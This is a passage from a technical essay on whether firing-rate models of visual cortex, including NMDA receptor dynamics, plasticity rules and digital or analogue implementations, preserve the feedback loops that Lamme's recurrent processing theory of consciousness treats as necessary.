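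Finally, a group has a limited number of cells, so its firing rate fluctuates by chance, and the fluctuations are larger in smaller groups. *Mind the Last Spike* (2019) represents this by adding a random term of size √(A/N) to the rate equation, where A is the group's rate and N is the number of cells. For a group firing at 20 spikes per second, measured over 5 milliseconds, the typical fluctuation is about 1.4 Hz with 2,000 cells and 6 Hz with 100. For a single cell it is 63 Hz, about three times the rate. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently given their shared input, so it underestimates the fluctuations of correlated cells.

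Without a random term, a rate model gives the same response every time it receives the same image from the same starting state. Monkeys' responses varied, and they sometimes missed figures that no mask had hidden. Noise could cause such misses in a loop near its threshold, where a small fluctuation would decide whether the loop became active. It is unknown whether this explains the monkeys' misses, but an emulation without noise could not produce misses by chance.

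### Adding the missing dynamics

Modellers have repaired rate equations without returning to individual spikes. The standard equation, which Schaffer and colleagues call the classic rate model, has one fixed time constant τ:

τ dr/dt = −r + r∞

Here r is the rate and r∞ is the rate the cells would settle at if the present input continued.

Ostojic and Brunel changed the time constant. Cells that already fire fast respond to new input more quickly, so they let it depend on the rate:

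τₑ dh/dt = −h + R I(t), with r = F(h) and τₑ = τₘ Δ F′ / r.

I(t) is the input current, R the membrane's resistance, and h the smoothed input in millivolts. The response curve F turns h into a rate, and F′ is its slope. τₘ is the membrane time constant, and Δ measures how abruptly a cell starts a spike, also in millivolts. The formula for the effective time constant, τₑ, uses the rate from the previous time step. If τₘ is 10 milliseconds, Δ is 1 millivolt, and F′ is 5 spikes per second per millivolt, τₑ is 5 milliseconds at a rate of 10 spikes per second. At 40 spikes per second, it would be 1.25 milliseconds if the slope stayed the same.

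This correction keeps the model accurate even for very strong signals, and it worked for a more detailed cell model with ion currents. It suits the exponential integrate-and-fire model, a simplified spiking neuron whose spikes start with a rapid but smooth upswing. It does not suit the simpler leaky integrate-and-fire model, which fires the moment it crosses a fixed threshold, because no single time constant describes how that cell responds to fast input. The correction also fails when noise is very weak, because the cell's firing rate then oscillates before settling, and an equation with one time constant cannot reproduce this even if the constant changes.

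Schaffer and colleagues dealt with the ringing. They made the rate a complex number, r̃, and took its real part as the actual firing rate. Augustin, Ladenbauer and colleagues (2017), in *Low-dimensional spike rate models derived from networks of adaptive integrate-and-fire neurons*, write the equation as

dr̃/dt = λ (r̃ − r∞).

The real part of λ is negative and makes disturbances die out, faster when firing is fast or irregular. The imaginary part makes them oscillate. If the input jumps and then stays constant, and the rate starts at r₀, the solution is

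r(t) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞) e^(−t/T) cos(2π r∞ t),

where −1/T is the real part of λ and 2πr∞ is approximately its imaginary part. For a population that goes from 10 to 50 spikes per second with T = 50 milliseconds, the rate overshoots to 83 Hz after 10 milliseconds, falls to 23 Hz after 20, and then settles at 50 in ever smaller swings. The classic model would climb from 10 to 50 without overshooting.

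A network with loops is the most important test for recurrent processing. Schaffer and colleagues randomly connected an excitatory and an inhibitory population and varied the connection strengths. In some ranges the spiking cells fired at a steady overall rate without synchrony, and in others they synchronised. Two complex-valued rate units predicted the boundary between these ranges fairly well, and very well for one of the three kinds of spiking cell. A pair of classic rate units never oscillated in the tested range. The complex-valued model also predicted that a purely excitatory network would never synchronise, but this was true for only one kind of cell.

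Schaffer and colleagues claim that their model is quantitatively accurate for CVs between about 0.1 and 0.7. They left out the time course of synapses, which can strongly affect the rates in a network. Augustin and colleagues later compared four reduced models with 50,000 spiking cells that also adapt, meaning that they fire less the longer they are driven. The basic complex-valued model was the least accurate of the four, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for moderately fast input but less for rapid input. A simpler model, which smoothed the mean and the variability of the input separately, had correlations above 0.95 throughout. But when strong, steady input drove the cells, a more elaborate variant of the complex-valued model did best. The builders of an emulation would therefore need to know how noisy the cells are before choosing an equation.

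Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, went further and derived rate equations that are exact. They used quadratic integrate-and-fire cells, whose voltage V obeys dV/dt = V² + input and resets after each spike. The cells differ in how much constant input they get. Instead of tracking each voltage, Montbrió and colleagues tracked the share of cells at each voltage and showed that this distribution keeps a simple shape, which the firing rate r and the mean voltage v fully determine. The result is

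dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r²

In these equations η̄ is the typical constant input to a cell, and Δ is how widely that input varies across cells (not the spike sharpness above). J is the strength of the connections among cells, and I(t) is input they all share. The term −π²r² represents the effect of the reset. When the rate rises, this term lowers the mean voltage, which then reduces the rate.

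With J = 15, η̄ = −5, Δ = 1 and no shared input, the steady states are r = 0.08, 0.47 and 1.03. If one unit of time stands for 10 milliseconds, these are about 8, 47 and 103 spikes per second. The middle state is unstable, so this loop is also bistable. Unlike in the simpler loop, activity spirals into the high state. After a small disturbance, the rate swings with a period of about 19 milliseconds, and the swings fade with a time constant of about 32 milliseconds. When Montbrió and colleagues simulated 10,000 spiking cells with these parameters, the equations matched the rate and the mean voltage, including the swings produced when cells briefly fired in step.

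The two-variable description is exact only under conditions that cortex does not meet. The network must have infinitely many cells, each connected to every other, and the cells' constant inputs must follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Simulations with other distributions, or with noise instead of fixed differences in input, gave similar but not identical behaviour. Pietras (2022) found in *Exact finite-dimensional description for networks of globally coupled spiking neurons* that six variables are needed instead of two if the cells can start from any arrangement of voltages. The starting arrangement can then determine which of two stable states the network ends up in.

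Other work supports the idea that a rate equation needs to represent synchrony in some way. *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism* (2017) makes this claim for fast oscillations in inhibitory networks. *Low-dimensional firing-rate dynamics for populations of renewal-type spiking neurons* (Pietras, Gallice and Schwalger, 2020) extended the approach to cells with refractory periods, and even its smallest model captured synchronisation and fast onsets.

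All these repairs restore the behavior of the population but not of each cell. The equations of Montbrió and colleagues can predict that a third of the cells are about to fire together, but not whether two cells with the same constant input will both be among them. The two patterns of half-volleys in the example would still look the same.

### Does conscious seeing depend on synchrony?

A corrected rate model loses little that could matter to recurrent processing theory if the loops in visual cortex work through firing rates, but it may lose the essential part if they work through exact coincidences between spikes in particular cells. Lamme does not list synchrony among his requirements, so it matters to his theory only if the loops need it to function.

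In Engel and Singer's temporal binding proposal, the timing of spikes carries information that firing rates do not. Imagine a red square and a green cross, with cells responding to each colour and each shape. All four groups of cells are active, and their rates alone do not show which colour goes with which shape. If the cells for "red" and "square" fire in one volley and those for "green" and "cross" in the next, the timing shows the pairing. This is the alternating pattern of the 100-neuron example. Singer argues more broadly in *The Ongoing Search for the Neuronal Correlate of Consciousness* that no single place in the cortex collects the results of all the others, so distributed areas need some way to form temporary networks suited to the task. He points out that groups of cells synchronise their firing in patterns that depend on attention, task and the state of the brain.

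The most direct evidence about awareness comes from experiments with masked words. In *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, a commentary on Lamme, Melloni reports that people consciously perceived masked words only when a burst of synchrony in the gamma band (very roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second) linked distant parts of the brain. Words that people did not perceive produced only local gamma oscillations, even when the brain had processed their meaning. Melloni agrees with Lamme that long-range integration distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing. She says they differ over what does the integrating, which Lamme attributes to feedback and horizontal connections and she attributes to synchrony.

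Synchrony and recurrent processing may be hard to separate, because areas that exchange signals in a loop will often oscillate in step. The observed link between synchrony and awareness could mean that synchrony produces awareness, or that it accompanies loops that would produce awareness without it. Masking also weakens the brain's response, and synchrony is harder to detect in a weak signal. Singer himself warns that most evidence relating neural activity to behaviour is correlational, which makes it hard to tell causes from by-products.

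Recordings from V1, where temporal binding should be easiest to find, count against it. Lamme and Spekreijse (1998), in *Neuronal synchrony does not represent texture segregation*, recorded from several V1 sites in awake monkeys viewing textured figures. If synchrony marks what belongs together, two sites should fire in step more often when both respond to the same surface than when one responds to the figure and the other to the background. Lamme and Spekreijse found no such relation, although firing rates do differ between figure and background.

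Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse (2004), in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex during contour grouping*, had monkeys work out which pieces of contour belonged together. Synchrony between V1 cells was again unrelated to the grouping, but the cells' firing rates varied together from trial to trial, most strongly for cells that responded to the same object. A rate model could represent that covariation if it included the shared fluctuations.

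These experiments tested grouping in V1, and Melloni's tested awareness across the whole brain, so the results do not contradict each other. A defender of synchrony could say that V1 was the wrong place to look, or that recordings from a few sites miss volleys that involve only a small share of cells. Both replies are possible, but they weaken temporal binding as a reason to reject rate models, because the sign of recurrent processing that Lamme relies on was found in V1.

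Rate models can also represent the kind of long-range synchrony in Melloni's evidence. When two areas oscillate in step at 40 cycles per second, the firing rates of their cells rise and fall together every 25 milliseconds, which is slow enough for Wilson and Cowan's averaging to preserve. Pairs of excitatory and inhibitory rate units oscillate in this way when the excitation recruits inhibition that then shuts it off, and feedback between two such pairs can synchronize their rhythms. So even if awareness required gamma synchrony between areas, an emulation without spikes could have that synchrony. But it could not reproduce changes in which cells fire in each volley unless it had a unit for every cell and let those units behave like spiking cells.

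I think it's more likely than not that firing rates are enough to capture what Lamme's loops compute, though the evidence is thin and mostly from V1. Coincident spikes might also matter for their effect on synapses, whether or not they contribute to grouping. A more decisive test would shift the spikes of chosen V1 cells by a few milliseconds, perhaps with optogenetics, while leaving each cell's rate unchanged. If a monkey still detected the figure and the late modulation survived, neither would depend on exact spike timing. If detection failed while the rates stayed the same, a rate emulation of V1 could reproduce every average in Lamme's recordings and still lack something the animal needs in order to see.

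## Plasticity and NMDA receptors in models without spikes

Even if firing rates carry all the information in Lamme's loops, a synapse might still react to coincident spikes. That could matter to the theory, because Lamme argued in 2006 that loops change synapses by keeping the cells they connect active together. If this is why loops matter, an emulation may need synapses that change, or at least the kind of activity that would change them. It may even need a counterpart of the NMDA receptor.

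### Learning rules for rates

The simplest Hebbian rule needs only two firing rates:

dw/dt = η r_pre r_post

Here w is the strength of a synapse, r_pre and r_post are the firing rates of the sending and receiving cells, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

Under this rule, the forward connection from L to H in the two-area loop strengthens in proportion to the product of the two groups' rates. Without feedback, both groups settle at 20 spikes per second, and the product is 400. With a loop gain of 0.5, both settle at 40 and the product is 1,600, so the connection strengthens four times as fast. For a loop gain of g, the loop speeds up learning by a factor of 1/(1 − g)². Ten milliseconds after the image appears, the rates are 13.5 and 5.5 and their product is 74, so the connection strengthens at about 5 percent of the speed that the loop eventually reaches.

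This rule only ever strengthens synapses. In the two-area loop, it would raise the forward weight from 1 towards 2, where the loop gain reaches 1 and activity no longer settles. A rule by Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, known as the BCM rule, avoids this:

dw/dt = η r_pre r_post (r_post − θ)

The synapse weakens when the receiving cell fires below the threshold θ and strengthens when the cell fires above it. The threshold rises if the cell has recently been very active, which stops the synapse from strengthening without limit. *Multicoding in neural information transfer suggested by mathematical analysis* gives the usual biological explanation that high-frequency firing lets a lot of calcium into the receiving cell and strengthens the synapse, while low-frequency firing lets in a little and weakens it.

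With θ at 30 spikes per second, the forward connection changes in proportion to 20 × 20 × (−10) = −4,000 without feedback and 40 × 40 × 10 = 16,000 with it. The same image therefore weakens the synapse when feedback is absent and strengthens it when feedback is present. This is a stronger version of Lamme's claim than the Hebbian rule gives, and it doesn't require spikes. The result depends on the threshold, since the synapse would strengthen in both cases if θ were 15.

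### When spike timing reduces to a rate

Experiments on pairs of cells suggested that synapses follow a more exact rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse strengthens if the receiving cell fires within some tens of milliseconds after the sending cell, and weakens if it fires shortly before. Modellers often write the change from one pair of spikes, t milliseconds apart, as

+A₊ e^(−t/τ₊) if the receiving cell fires second, and −A₋ e^(−t/τ₋) if it fires first.

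Suppose A₊ is 1 percent, A₋ is 0.5 percent, τ₊ is 20 milliseconds and τ₋ is 50 milliseconds. If the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, the synapse gains 0.61 percent. If it fires 10 milliseconds before the sending cell, the synapse loses 0.41 percent.

Now let both cells fire at random and independently of each other. To get the average change, we add up the effects of all the pairs. Each spike of the sending cell brings an expected gain of A₊τ₊ r_post and an expected loss of A₋τ₋ r_post, so

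dw/dt = (A₊τ₊ − A₋τ₋) r_pre r_post.

The remaining Hebbian rule does not depend on spike times. Its constant can be negative, and is negative here because the window for weakening has the larger area. At 20 spikes per second, the synapse weakens by 0.1 percent with each spike of the sending cell, and the loss is larger at higher rates.

That result assumes that every pair of spikes counts. If each spike of the sending cell pairs only with the nearest spike of the receiving cell on either side, the average becomes

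dw/dt = r_pre r_post [A₊/(r_post + 1/τ₊) − A₋/(r_post + 1/τ₋)].

With the same four constants, the bracketed term is zero when the receiving cell fires at 10 spikes per second. The synapse weakens below that rate and strengthens above it, as in the BCM rule. So two versions of the timing rule that produce the same change for any isolated pair of spikes can produce opposite changes during ongoing activity.

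A third version fits some experiments better. In this triplet rule, a synapse strengthens only when the receiving cell fires twice in fairly quick succession, with the sending cell's spike shortly before the second of the two. For independent random firing, its average is exactly

dw/dt = c r_pre r_post (r_post − θ),

which is the BCM rule with a fixed threshold. The constants c and θ follow from the sizes and durations of the spike effects.

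All three reductions require the two cells' spikes to be independent given their firing rates, so they fail to the extent that one cell's spikes tend to come just before or after the other's.

### How much timing adds

The error can be large. Suppose that 20 percent of the sending cell's spikes, beyond what chance would produce, precede a spike of the receiving cell by 10 milliseconds. Suppose also that the triplet rule has a threshold θ of 10 spikes per second, a 20-millisecond window for strengthening, and a 100-millisecond trace of the receiving cell's earlier spike. Including the correlated spikes in the average then gives the same equation, but with θ lower by about 7 spikes per second.

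| Rate of receiving cell (Hz) | Change without correlation | Change with correlation | Rate that gives the same change without correlation (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +200 | +342 | 24 |
| 5 | −25 | +10 | 11 |

The changes are in arbitrary units per spike of the sending cell. At 20 spikes per second, timing makes the synapse grow about 70 percent faster, as would raising the rate by only 4 spikes per second. At 5 spikes per second, timing reverses the direction of the change, and the rate would have to more than double to have the same effect.

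Simulations support the first line of the table more than the second. Graupner, Wallisch and Ostojic (2016), in *Natural Firing Patterns Imply Low Sensitivity of Synaptic Plasticity to Spike Timing*, point out that laboratory protocols make cells fire regularly with a fixed delay between their spikes, whereas cells in an intact cortex fire irregularly with varying delays. In simulations of several plasticity models under natural firing, they found that timing had less influence than the regular protocols suggest, and that a modest change in firing rate could produce the same synaptic change. The conclusion does not seem to depend on one model of the synapse. In an earlier report, *Natural firing patterns reduce sensitivity of synaptic plasticity to spike-timing* (2013), Graupner and Ostojic used three models, based on calcium, voltage and spike times, all fitted to the same measurements from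 brain tissue.

The correlation between any one synapse and its target is also likely to be weak. A cell with 8,000 synapses, each active 5 times per second, receives 40,000 spikes per second. If it fires 10 times per second, each incoming spike accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an outgoing one, far less than the 20 percent in the example. The plasticity argument therefore depends on synchrony, because at that strength timing could matter only if many inputs fire together, as in the volleys that make two cells' spikes coincide ten times as often at the same average rate.

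Low firing rates are harder to judge. *Robustness of STDP to spike timing jitter* reports that plasticity dependent on NMDA receptors is fragile when spike times vary, especially at 1 spike per second. It also reports that irregular stimulation at that rate prevents the weakening that regular stimulation causes in neocortex. That would remove some of the cases in which timing should matter most. But *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* treats it as unclear whether rate or timing predominates under natural activity.

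The equivalence Graupner and colleagues found between spike timing and firing rate is also of limited help to an emulation. A rise of 4 spikes per second could replace the effect of timing, but that rise does not happen in the emulated brain. A rate rule that receives the brain's actual rates would compute a change of 200 where the real synapse changes by 342. The emulation would still learn, probably in the right direction, but its connections would slowly diverge from those of the person it copies. In a loop where excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, a difference of a few percent can reverse the effect of feedback.

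A rate model can also mispredict plasticity by leaving out interactions between neighbouring synapses, which is a separate problem from leaving out spikes. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* describes a detailed model of a single neuron, with dendrites and ion channels, in which plasticity was highly robust to trial-to-trial variation. Firing rate predicted much of the plasticity, but the change at one synapse also depended on activity at its neighbours. A Wilson-Cowan rate model would need extra variables for stretches of dendrite to capture this.

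### A slow receptor in a rate equation

AMPA and NMDA receptors carry most of the fast excitation in cortex. AMPA receptors open when transmitter arrives and close within a few milliseconds, while NMDA receptors stay open much longer. NMDA receptors also act as coincidence detectors, because magnesium ions block their channels unless the cell is already excited.

Modellers have included NMDA receptors in equations without spikes for years, mostly to study decisions. In a typical task a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and judges whether they drift left or right. One spiking model of this task has a group of excitatory cells for each answer, and the two groups compete. Wong and Wang reduced it to two variables, as *Neuromorphic Implementation of Attractor Dynamics in a Two-Variable Winner-Take-All Circuit with NMDARs* recounts. Each variable, s, stands for the fraction of NMDA channels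 that are open at the synapses made by one group:

ds/dt = −s/τ + (1 − s) γ r

Here r is the group's firing rate. *A circuit mechanism for decision-making biases and NMDA receptor hypofunction* uses 100 milliseconds for τ and 0.641 for γ. The first term describes channels closing, and the second describes channels opening in proportion to the firing rate. Only closed channels can open, so s cannot exceed 1.

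The reduction works because NMDA receptors are slow. *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits* gives decay times of about 100 milliseconds for NMDA receptors, 5 for the main inhibitory receptors and 2 for AMPA receptors. The other receptors reach steady state almost at once on the NMDA timescale, so a modeller can compute the firing rates from the current values of s instead of giving each rate its own differential equation. According to *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, both the spiking model and the reduced one reproduced most of the behaviour and recordings from the monkey experiments.

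Setting ds/dt to zero gives the steady value, s = γτr/(1 + γτr).

| Firing rate (Hz) | Steady fraction of open channels | Time constant of the approach (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 76 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 44 |
| 40 | 0.72 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 13 |

Doubling the rate from 20 to 40 raises s by only 28 percent. Feedback through this variable would therefore level off at high rates, which gives a loop a built-in limit.

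The time constants also suggest why the two receptors might contribute to different phases of vision. If a group starts firing at 20 spikes per second, s reaches 0.11 after 10 milliseconds, a fifth of its final value. An AMPA variable with a time constant of 2 milliseconds would complete more than 99 percent of its rise in that time. NMDA receptors therefore contribute little while the feedforward sweep passes through one level, and much more to an exchange that lasts 100 milliseconds or longer. When the group stops firing, s takes 100 milliseconds to drop to about a third of its value, so some feedback continues after the activity that caused it has ended.

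This equation leaves out the property that matters most for plasticity. It depends on the rate of the sending cells only, so the channels open just as readily if the receiving cells are silent. To restore coincidence detection, a modeller can multiply s by the fraction of channels that magnesium does not block. A standard formula for that fraction, at a typical magnesium concentration, is

B(V) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.062V)/3.57),

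where V is the receiving cell's voltage in millivolts. At −70 millivolts, near rest, B is about 0.04. At −40 millivolts it is 0.23, five times as high. A rate model that also tracks the mean voltage of each population, as the equations of Montbrió and colleagues do, has the variable it needs once someone scales it to real voltages. The product of s and B could then stand for calcium entry and drive a rule like BCM. The mean voltage would miss the brief, large changes during spikes, when B is close to 1, so the result would still be an approximation.

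### Blocking the receptor in monkeys and people

The best evidence that NMDA receptors matter for recurrent processing comes from macaque V1. In *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012), Self, Kooijmans and colleagues, including Lamme, recorded from all the layers of V1 at once, injected drugs near the middle layers, and compared the cells' responses to figures and to background. A drug that blocks AMPA receptors strongly reduced the activity evoked by the image itself but had no effect on figure-ground modulation. Two drugs that block NMDA receptors, APV and ifenprodil, reduced the modulation. APV also slightly lowered the response to the image, while ifenprodil raised it.

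The ifenprodil result is the most informative because it means the loss of modulation was not just a side effect of weaker firing. It also fits a rate model well, since a modeller could imitate these drugs by reducing the NMDA part of the feedback or the AMPA part of the forward drive.

Feedback does not always work through NMDA receptors, however. In *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013) had two monkeys attend either to a bar in a V1 cell's receptive field or to another place, and released drugs within 20 to 40 micrometres of the electrode. Attention raises V1 firing, and researchers usually attribute this to feedback too. In the 82 cells analysed with APV, which blocks NMDA receptors, the drug lowered firing overall but left the relative increase from attention intact. Attention normally also makes a cell's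 response vary less from trial to trial and reduces the fluctuations that neighbouring cells share, but it did neither when NMDA receptors were blocked. Blocking AMPA receptors did not stop attention from reducing the shared fluctuations.

Herrero and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results conflict with those of Self and colleagues. The earlier injections near the middle layers could have changed activity elsewhere in V1 indirectly, or figure-ground signals and attention may use different feedback connections. Under either explanation, Wilson and Cowan's mean-field equations cannot represent the receptor's effect in this experiment, because they leave out both kinds of fluctuation. A modeller would need to add equations for the variances and correlations as well as s, which is possible without spikes.

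Researchers cannot inject a drug into V1 in people, and they have to infer loops from signals at the scalp. In the double-blind study *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers 20 milligrams of memantine, which blocks NMDA receptors, on one day and a placebo on another. The first experiment had 29 participants, and the second had 27 new ones.

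While volunteers looked at Kanizsa figures, the researchers recorded their EEG and used a computer program to try to decode three features of the images. The first was which way up the figure was, which changes the local contrast and is registered in the feedforward sweep. The second was whether separate line elements were aligned, which the brain probably detects through horizontal connections. The third was whether an illusory triangle was present, which it detects through feedback. In the first experiment, decoding was most accurate 86, 242 and 273 milliseconds after the image appeared, respectively. Masking barely affected the first signal but abolished the other two, as one would expect if they reflect recurrent processing.

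Noorman and colleagues predicted that memantine would make the illusory triangle harder to decode, but the drug made decoding easier in both experiments. In the first, it clearly improved decoding of an unmasked triangle (p < 0.001) but did not reliably change decoding of contrast or alignment. In the second, the improvement was significant only when the triangle was unmasked and relevant to the task (p = 0.002), and decoding of alignment also improved slightly. The researchers caution that the statistical tests did not establish that the effect depends on attention.

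They offer several possible explanations for the reversed direction. Memantine also acts on other receptors, it may block NMDA receptors mainly on inhibitory cells, and it may make brain signals less variable, which would help the program without strengthening any loop. The last explanation would fit Noorman's doubts about whether the decoding gain had any function, since memantine did not change how well people detected the triangle. But detection was often close to perfect or at chance, so it had little room to change.

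Memantine had no detectable effect on learning during the task either. This is weak evidence against the theory, because 20 milligrams blocks only some of the NMDA receptors. But it leaves a change in an EEG signal as the only evidence linking the receptor to recurrent loops in people, and that change went in the unexpected direction and came without a change in what participants reported seeing.

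Making the NMDA receptor a condition for seeing raises a further difficulty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Core Differences in Synaptic Signaling Between Primary Visual and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that V1 cells' responses to visual stimuli depend on AMPA receptors, with only subtle NMDA contributions, whereas cells in part of the prefrontal cortex depend mainly on NMDA receptors. If seeing depended on NMDA-driven firing, prefrontal cortex would have more of it than V1, where Lamme's work began, yet he thinks that frontal loops add only access.

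### Three demands

"Loops matter because they trigger plasticity" could place three different demands on an emulation, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The strictest reading of the argument requires synapses to actually change, so a rate model with a BCM rule meets the requirement but one with fixed weights does not. This requirement is hard to believe. We see a face within a few hundred milliseconds, but a synapse generally takes seconds or minutes to reach a lasting new strength, so the experience would depend on something that had yet to happen. The requirement also implies that a drug that froze every synapse in visual cortex without altering its activity would abolish seeing at once.

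A weaker requirement is that the activity must be of a kind that would change synapses if they could change. This fits Lamme's argument better, because it makes plasticity a mark of the right kind of activity. A model with fixed weights can meet this requirement, and its builders can check by applying the brain's plasticity rule to the firing rates on both sides of each connection. In the example with a threshold of 30 spikes per second, the activity would weaken the synapse without the loop, when the receiving cell fires at 20 spikes per second, and strengthen it with the loop, when the cell fires at 40. The requirement therefore separates the two cases only if it specifies strengthening, which is what Hebb described, and the threshold lies between those two rates.

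This demand has to refer to the brain's own plasticity rule, because a modeller can invent a rule under which any activity changes a connection. It also cannot replace the requirement for loops. If someone recorded the rates of L and H and played them back through two unconnected units, every product of rates would be the same, so the playback would meet the demand without any loop. Spike timing adds some uncertainty too. If visual cortex fires in volleys at low rates, a calculation from average rates could predict weakening where the real synapse would strengthen.

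The remaining requirement is the NMDA receptor itself. No rate model literally meets it, because the model represents the receptor with a number, s, rather than a protein. Spiking network models don't contain the protein either, so this requirement gives no reason to prefer them. If only the receptor's behavior matters, a rate model can include its slowness and saturation with one extra equation, and its voltage dependence with a second factor.

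| Rate model | Do synapses change? | Would the activity change them? | Is the receptor present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No | Yes, where rates determine the change | No |
| With a learning rule | Yes | Yes, under the rule it contains | No |
| With an NMDA variable and fixed weights | No | Yes, with the same limit on timing | Only its slowness and saturation, unless the modeller adds voltage |

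An experiment could show whether the receptor matters apart from the loops it supports. Researchers would block NMDA receptors in a monkey's V1 until figure-ground modulation disappeared, then restore the modulation another way, for example by using light to make the feedback fibres fire more. If the monkey stopped detecting the figure under the drug and detected it again when the modulation returned, the receptor would be one way of running the loop, and a model could use a different mechanism without losing anything the monkey needs to detect the figure. If the monkey still missed the figure after the modulation returned, the case for the receptor would be much stronger than it is now.

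## Loops in the equations and loops in the computer

A rate emulation of visual cortex would have loops in its equations, but those equations would almost certainly run on a digital computer. An ordinary computer has no separate physical part for each group of neurons, and no parts that excite one another as the groups do. Because Lamme's theory is about neurons that act on each other, it matters whether the loops still exist when a computer runs the equations.

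### One step of the program

A digital computer cannot follow a continuous change, so it advances the equations in small steps, a procedure called numerical integration. Take the two-area loop of L and H again, with its drive of 20 spikes per second, loop gain of 0.5 and time constants of 10 milliseconds. The simplest method, Euler's, works out how fast each rate is changing now and assumes that it keeps changing at that speed for the next millisecond:

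new L = L + 0.1 × (−L + 20 + 0.5H)

new H = H + 0.1 × (−H + L)

The factor 0.1 is the one-millisecond step divided by the time constant. The program reads L and H from memory, computes both new rates from the old ones, writes the results over the old values, and begins again.

| Time (ms) | L (Hz) | H (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.43 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 13.74 | 5.41 |

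H stays at zero in the first step because the program computes it from the old L, which was still zero. Feedback first reaches L in the third step, where it adds only 0.01. After ten steps L is at 13.7, against 13.5 in the exact solution, and a step ten times shorter would cut the error roughly tenfold. With steps as long as 12 milliseconds, the program's rates never settle at 40, although they do in the exact solution.

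### Where the loop is

The loop is easy to find in the equations, because H appears in the equation for L and L appears in the equation for H. Whether the program also contains a loop depends on what we count as one. Researchers who look for signs of consciousness in AI systems distinguish two kinds of recurrence. A network has implementational recurrence if its neurons are individual physical things whose earlier output influences their later input, so that they process information repeatedly, as neurons in the brain do. It has only algorithmic recurrence if it repeatedly applies the same operations to its own results, without particular physical parts that act on each other in a loop.

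The program above has algorithmic recurrence, but so does almost any simulation, including one of a cooling cup of tea. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that a step-by-step simulation computes each neuron's next state from its current one. This creates a loop in the calculation even if the modelled network has no feedback. If we cut the connection from H to L, for example, the first line of the program becomes new L = 0.9L + 2, which still computes L from its previous value.

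The theory therefore needs a narrower sense of algorithmic recurrence, such as L affecting its own later value through H. Even the "pure" version of the theory in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which disregards content and biology, requires structured feedback through which a system re-evaluates information.

But a program can produce the right rates without any such path. Let p be L's distance from its steady value of 40 plus 0.707 times H's distance from its own steady value, and let q be the first distance minus 0.707 times the second. In each one-millisecond step p shrinks by 2.9 percent and q by 17.1 percent, and neither affects the other. A second program could store only p and q and compute L and H from them whenever it printed the rates. It would print the same numbers as the first program, with no loop between its two variables.

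This trick works because the units are linear as long as their rates are positive. Thresholds and sigmoid curves generally rule it out, so the loops in a realistic network would be harder to remove. Still, because the trick sometimes works, we cannot tell from a list of computed rates, however accurate, whether the program that produced them has a loop. We have to look at how it computes them.

The hardware resembles the brain less than the program does. Memory cells hold L and H as patterns of charge. The processor copies these patterns, multiplies and adds, and writes back the results, using the same arithmetic circuits for every unit in the model. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe language models on graphics processors in similar terms. The algorithm may have dense mutual dependencies, but the transistors that carry out different parts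 of it do not constrain each other, because a fixed schedule moves data between memory and processor.

That description is right about the transistors, but it may understate how much of a loop the machine contains. The charge that stores H affects the charge that later stores L, and vice versa, so a kind of causal loop runs through the hardware, one leg at a time, by way of a shared processor. Chandaria and colleagues allow that a computer might have genuine causal integration at a coarser scale if its subsystems read from and write to a shared state, if a disturbance to one spreads widely through the rest, and if cutting the links between them makes the whole system collapse. The two-area program meets the first condition and arguably the second, but cutting its feedback only halves L, which falls short of the collapse that the third requires.

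### Two capacitors

An engineer could also build the loop as an analogue circuit, using the voltage on a capacitor to represent each rate. A 0.1-microfarad capacitor that leaks through a 100-kilohm resistor has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and 1 volt can stand for 20 spikes per second. One amplifier drives capacitor H with the voltage on capacitor L. Another drives L with half the voltage on H plus a constant external input of 1 volt. If the amplifiers pass only positive signals, the voltages obey the same equations as the rates, and the voltage on L rises to 2 volts along the same curve.

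In this circuit, both voltages change at once and continuously act on each other. If someone holds H at zero volts with a wire, L immediately starts to fall towards 1 volt and reaches 1.37 volts after 10 milliseconds. A programmer who overwrote the stored H with zero at every step would see nearly the same fall. But the digital program could also stop for a week between two steps and then continue from the same values, whereas a circuit without power would lose its charge.

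The capacitors have implementational recurrence without spikes. Chandaria and colleagues give the neuromorphic chip as an example of hardware with the right physical organisation. Such chips keep memory and processing in the same place and often use spiking units, but the spikes don't close the loop.

### What spiking emulations share

A spiking emulation on an ordinary computer has the same problem as a rate emulation. The program stores a voltage for each cell, updates it, and checks whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the program records the spike as an entry in a list and adds a number to the stored input of every target cell. Anyone who thinks a simulated rate loop isn't a real loop should say the same about a simulated spiking loop, so the worry about computers is no reason to prefer spiking models.

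Rate models have a difficulty of their own because they let one number stand for many cells. The excitatory cells in a cortical column of about 2,000 neurons excite one another through a great many horizontal connections. A Wilson-Cowan model with a pair of units for each column reduces all of these loops to the term c₁E, through which the population's activity contributes to its own input. This term no longer describes two things that act on each other, and in an analogue circuit it would be a single capacitor feeding itself.

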